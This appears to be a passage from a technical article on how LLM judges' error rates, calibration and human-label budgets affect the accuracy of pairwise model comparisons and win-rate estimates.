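Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs from unequal models, whichever model people prefer, but on only 60% of close pairs. If people prefer X on 60% of the close pairs, the judge picks X on 52%. Correcting with the 90% rates gives (0.52 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 52.5%, so most of X's lead disappears. The same mistake can also create a lead. If the models are tied, and the judge agrees with people 65% of the time when they prefer X and 55% when they prefer Y, it picks X on 55% of pairs. Correcting with the old rates raises this to 56%. More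 data would narrow the confidence interval without removing the error.

The published tests of the method don't cover this case. They used six models from 2023, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, each against randomly chosen opponents, and drew the labeled pairs at random from the same comparisons. The measurements of the seven judges came from comparing Alpaca-13B's answers with other models' answers. Nobody selected these pairs for closeness, so the rates for two neighboring models on a current leaderboard may well be lower. Even in these tests, with a tenth of the pairs used for calibration, the 95% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

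High agreement on a whole test set can also hide failures on the pairs in dispute. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had language models check BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Checkers that had to pick one sentence from each pair matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, but they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person found 47%. Pairs with rejected labels made up 5.5% of the benchmark, so missing most of them barely lowered overall agreement.

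The safest course is to draw the labeled pairs at random from the comparison the evaluator wants to report. If that is impossible, the evaluator can measure the rates separately for small and large gaps in quality, then apply each set of rates to pairs with gaps of that size. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a stratified method of this kind for judges whose accuracy varies across types of output.

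However, an even win rate doesn't imply that the judge's rates are low. If each model clearly wins about half the prompts, the judge's rates might be 0.9, and detecting a 52% win rate would take 7,700 comparisons instead of 122,500.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators can also combine the human votes with the judge's verdicts. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the evaluator takes the judge's result on a large set of pairs and adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on a labeled sample. If the judge gives X a 55% win rate on the large set, and on the sample the judge gives X 54% while people give it 51%, the evaluator subtracts 3 points and estimates 52%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor, so with enough labels the estimate should be no worse than one from the human votes alone.

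Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of pairs that people labeled, *N* is the number that the judge compared, and ρ is the correlation between the people's verdicts and the judge's. When the models are evenly matched and both rates equal *q*, ρ is 2*q* − 1. The next table shows what 500 human labels are worth if the judge compares 10,000 pairs.

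| Both rates | ρ² | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 520 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 590 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 760 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1,280 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. For evenly matched models, these thresholds correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most closely matched MT-Bench models, so by this rule it should have been dropped as a judge for those pairs.

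*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can multiply the value of a random sample of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many pairs it compares. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses only the two sets of verdicts and treats each verdict as right or wrong. At rates of 0.6, the maximum gain is 4%.

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This fits question answering, where the judge and the model attempt the same questions. It is harder to apply to pairwise comparison, because the theorem then compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's win rate. When candidates are close, that win rate may be only 52%, and even a mediocre judge's agreement rate will exceed it. The general limit still holds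 for pairwise comparison, though. When Dorner and colleagues analyzed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the possible reduction in labels came close to half for some models but never reached it.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs could overstate one model's win rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true win rates differ by more than 30 points. Errors will rarely be this lopsided in practice, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

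Evaluators shouldn't run significance tests on raw verdicts. In one of Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to a false finding of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even a small bias toward one model can produce such an error. If a judge's bias raises one model's win rate by two percentage points over 10,000 pairs, the shift is four standard errors and looks highly significant.

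PPI corrects for such a lean only if the evaluator picks the labeled pairs at random and keeps them separate from any pairs used to improve the judge's prompt. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per condition, which is a minimum for the method to work properly. Detecting a two-point lead still takes thousands of effective labels.

### Picking one answer out of four

Developers also use judges to choose among several answers to the same prompt. Averaging over prompts can't correct a wrong choice on any one of them, so this use depends on how well the judge separates close answers.

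Landesberg's main study tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them written under different instructions, and the fourth came from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored every answer out of 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The reference was a quality score already stored with each answer, not a new human vote.

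GPT-5 picked the best of four answers for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice. It captured 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice, so if a random choice had an average quality of 0.70 and the best answer 0.80, choosing with this judge would give about 0.72.

This was hard to foresee from the overall correlation of 0.47, which fell to 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, leaving only 19% for differences between the answers a developer would choose from. Restricting the range of scores this much would by itself lower a correlation of 0.47 to about 0.23. GPT-5 was therefore no worse at comparing answers to the same prompt than its overall correlation implied, but the task was much harder.

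Ties made the problem worse, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. On the 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 judged both by scoring and by direct comparison, direct comparison raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both figures were inflated by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison was still much less accurate on close pairs, and was right on 66.3% of pairs with small gaps compared with 94.1% of those with large gaps. When scoring produced a tie but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

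The improvement may be smaller with four answers. Comparing every pair takes six judgments per prompt instead of four, and Landesberg reports that the gains did not always hold in stricter tests with a limited number of judgments. A developer should measure what share of the possible gain the judge captures on the actual task. A low share matters most when the best answer is much better than a typical one, because a bad choice among nearly equal answers loses little quality.

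### When a biased metric beats a few human ratings

An automated judge sometimes ranks models more accurately than people do, even if its individual verdicts are worse. Human ratings of a small sample vary a lot by chance. An automated judge can score every output, so chance hardly affects its result, although it may be consistently wrong.

Suppose two translation systems differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 600 ratings per system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1.4 points, and people identify the better system 76% of the time. Now suppose a metric has no sampling noise, but its bias distorts the difference by an amount that varies across pairs of systems with a standard deviation of 1 point. It will be right for 84% of pairs that differ by 1 point. People are more accurate than the metric once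 they give more than 1,250 ratings per system, and with 5,000 they are right 98% of the time.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, found this effect in four years of translation data covering 1,324 pairs of systems. After they corrected for noise, BERTScore picked the wrong system in 8.6% of pairs, about as often as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system would. The full human evaluation, which used well over a thousand ratings per system, was wrong in about 4.7%.

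Human judges have the most trouble telling systems apart when they are close in quality. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a 1-point difference between systems would take at least 10,000 ratings, even if the annotator scored every translation correctly, because quality varies from one translation to the next. The five best Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

A steady metric has this advantage only if its bias is small. For summaries, the best of the five metrics tested was wrong on about 29% of system pairs, compared with 4.5% for people. A larger test set would have barely reduced the metric's error. The analysis also assumes that human ratings are right on average, so it can't detect a bias that most raters share.

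A judge's bias distorts a ranking only to the extent that it favors one candidate more than the other. Two versions of the same model probably write in a similar style, so a judge that overrates one will tend to overrate the other by about as much. Models from different developers are riskier to compare, especially if one of them is the judge. GPT-5.5 ranked its own medical answers too highly, and adding more questions would not have corrected the result.

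### Validating a judge when labels barely overlap

All of these methods need human labels, and many datasets come from large groups of people who each labeled only a few items. The alternative annotator test can't use such data because it requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, though each item still needs at least three human labels.

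The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows several labelers. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the judge's label and measures agreement again. By default, the judge passes if the evaluator can be 95% confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. The evaluator doesn't need to know who gave which label.

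Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLM judges on 20 datasets, 11 of which the older tests could not handle. About 100 items were often enough. Judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 47.3% when each used its best prompting method. The second figure is probably somewhat too high if the researchers used the same data to choose the prompt and to test it.

This test works poorly on close pairs because it measures whether the judge preserves the agreement between people, and there may be little agreement to preserve. If each person picks the better answer 60% of the time, alpha is only about 0.04. Replacing one of three labels with a coin toss would lower alpha by less than 0.03, and the test allows a drop of nearly 0.10, so with enough items a judge that chose at random would pass.

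Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. At that level, a coin toss would fail because it would lower alpha by 0.13, and the test allows only 0.08. When verdicts are evenly split, an alpha of 0.2 means each person is right about 72% of the time. An evaluator should check alpha on the close pairs separately, since easy pairs can lift the overall figure above 0.2.

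### Choosing what to change

When a test can't separate two candidates, evaluators usually run more comparisons. This is worthwhile if the judge's rates are high and an earlier check has shown that it favors neither model. At rates of 0.9, automated verdicts are cheap enough to make 7,700 comparisons practical, but at 0.6 the money is better spent elsewhere.

Having people label new pairs is usually more useful than having them relabel old ones, except when measuring how often people agree with each other. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result for large budgets under particular assumptions. If people are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three on one pair provides only about 73% as much information about the win rate as one vote on each of three pairs.

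Harder prompts can help far more than extra pairs. If they raise the better model's win rate from 52% to 55% and the judge's rates from 0.6 to 0.7, the number of comparisons needed falls from 122,500 to 4,900. Wei and Jia similarly suggest choosing test items that best separate two systems. The evaluator should choose the prompts using other models, because picking those on which X happened to beat Y would guarantee a win for X. The result applies only to hard prompts, so a developer whose users mostly ask easy questions may learn that X is better at something those users rarely need. The gain also disappears if the prompts are so hard that the judge can no longer follow the answers.

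Checkable criteria make the judge more accurate without changing the prompts. They help when the evaluator can write down what makes an answer good, such as the facts it must contain or the tests a program must pass. Judging is then much easier than answering, and this is the main exception to the limit that Dorner and colleagues found. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could multiply the value of the human labels by as much as four instead of two. But criteria don't separate two answers that both meet them, and the qualities that make one polished essay better than another may be ones that nobody managed to write down.

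Expert labels are worth their higher price when experts are much more accurate than other people. By the same arithmetic as for judges, one verdict from an expert who is right 80% of the time provides as much information about the win rate as nine verdicts from people who are right 60% of the time, so an expert label that costs five times as much is still the better buy.

Experts are most useful on the cases that divide LLM judges. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a panel of five LLM judges assessed whether an AI agent's behavior was safe. The panel's verdict matched the human label in 37 of the 38 cases where all five agreed, but in only 29 of the 46 where they were divided.

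Sending experts mainly to the doubtful pairs can add little precision to an estimated win rate. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 7,000 confident verdicts and 60% of 3,000 doubtful ones, and each candidate wins half the pairs in each group. With 500 human labels alone, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Combining those labels with the judge's verdicts lowers it to 1.4, and moving about a hundred labels from the confident group to the doubtful one lowers it only to 1.3. Expert review helps much more when each verdict matters individually, such as when the chosen answer goes to a patient.

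Some of the review still has to be random, to catch errors that all the judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that adjusts which cases humans review as results come in. In simulations, the method stayed valid even when every judge failed on the same 8% of cases, because it picked cases partly at random. Poor judges only increased the number of human labels it needed.

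The evaluator may also report a tie if the difference seems too small to be worth finding. For single pairs, requiring a minimum gap between the judge's scores can prevent overconfident verdicts. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides. The judge agreed with people's choices about half the time when its scores for two versions differed by less than two points, compared with 87.0% when they differed by more than ten. The benchmark therefore treats gaps under two points as ties. When people's own ties were counted, this raised agreement only from 51.2% to 52.6%, so the threshold removes unreliable wins but doesn't identify the pairs that people consider equal.

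Failing to find a difference between two models is not enough to show that they are tied. Suppose a judge known to be right 60% of the time, whichever output is better, picks X in half of 10,000 comparisons. The raw result is 50% with a margin of error of one point, but correcting for the judge's errors widens the margin to five points, so X's true win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. If a two-point difference would change the decision, the evaluator should report that the test was too weak to detect one. The evaluator can declare a tie only when the whole corrected interval lies within the range that makes no practical difference. The developer can then choose the cheaper or faster model.
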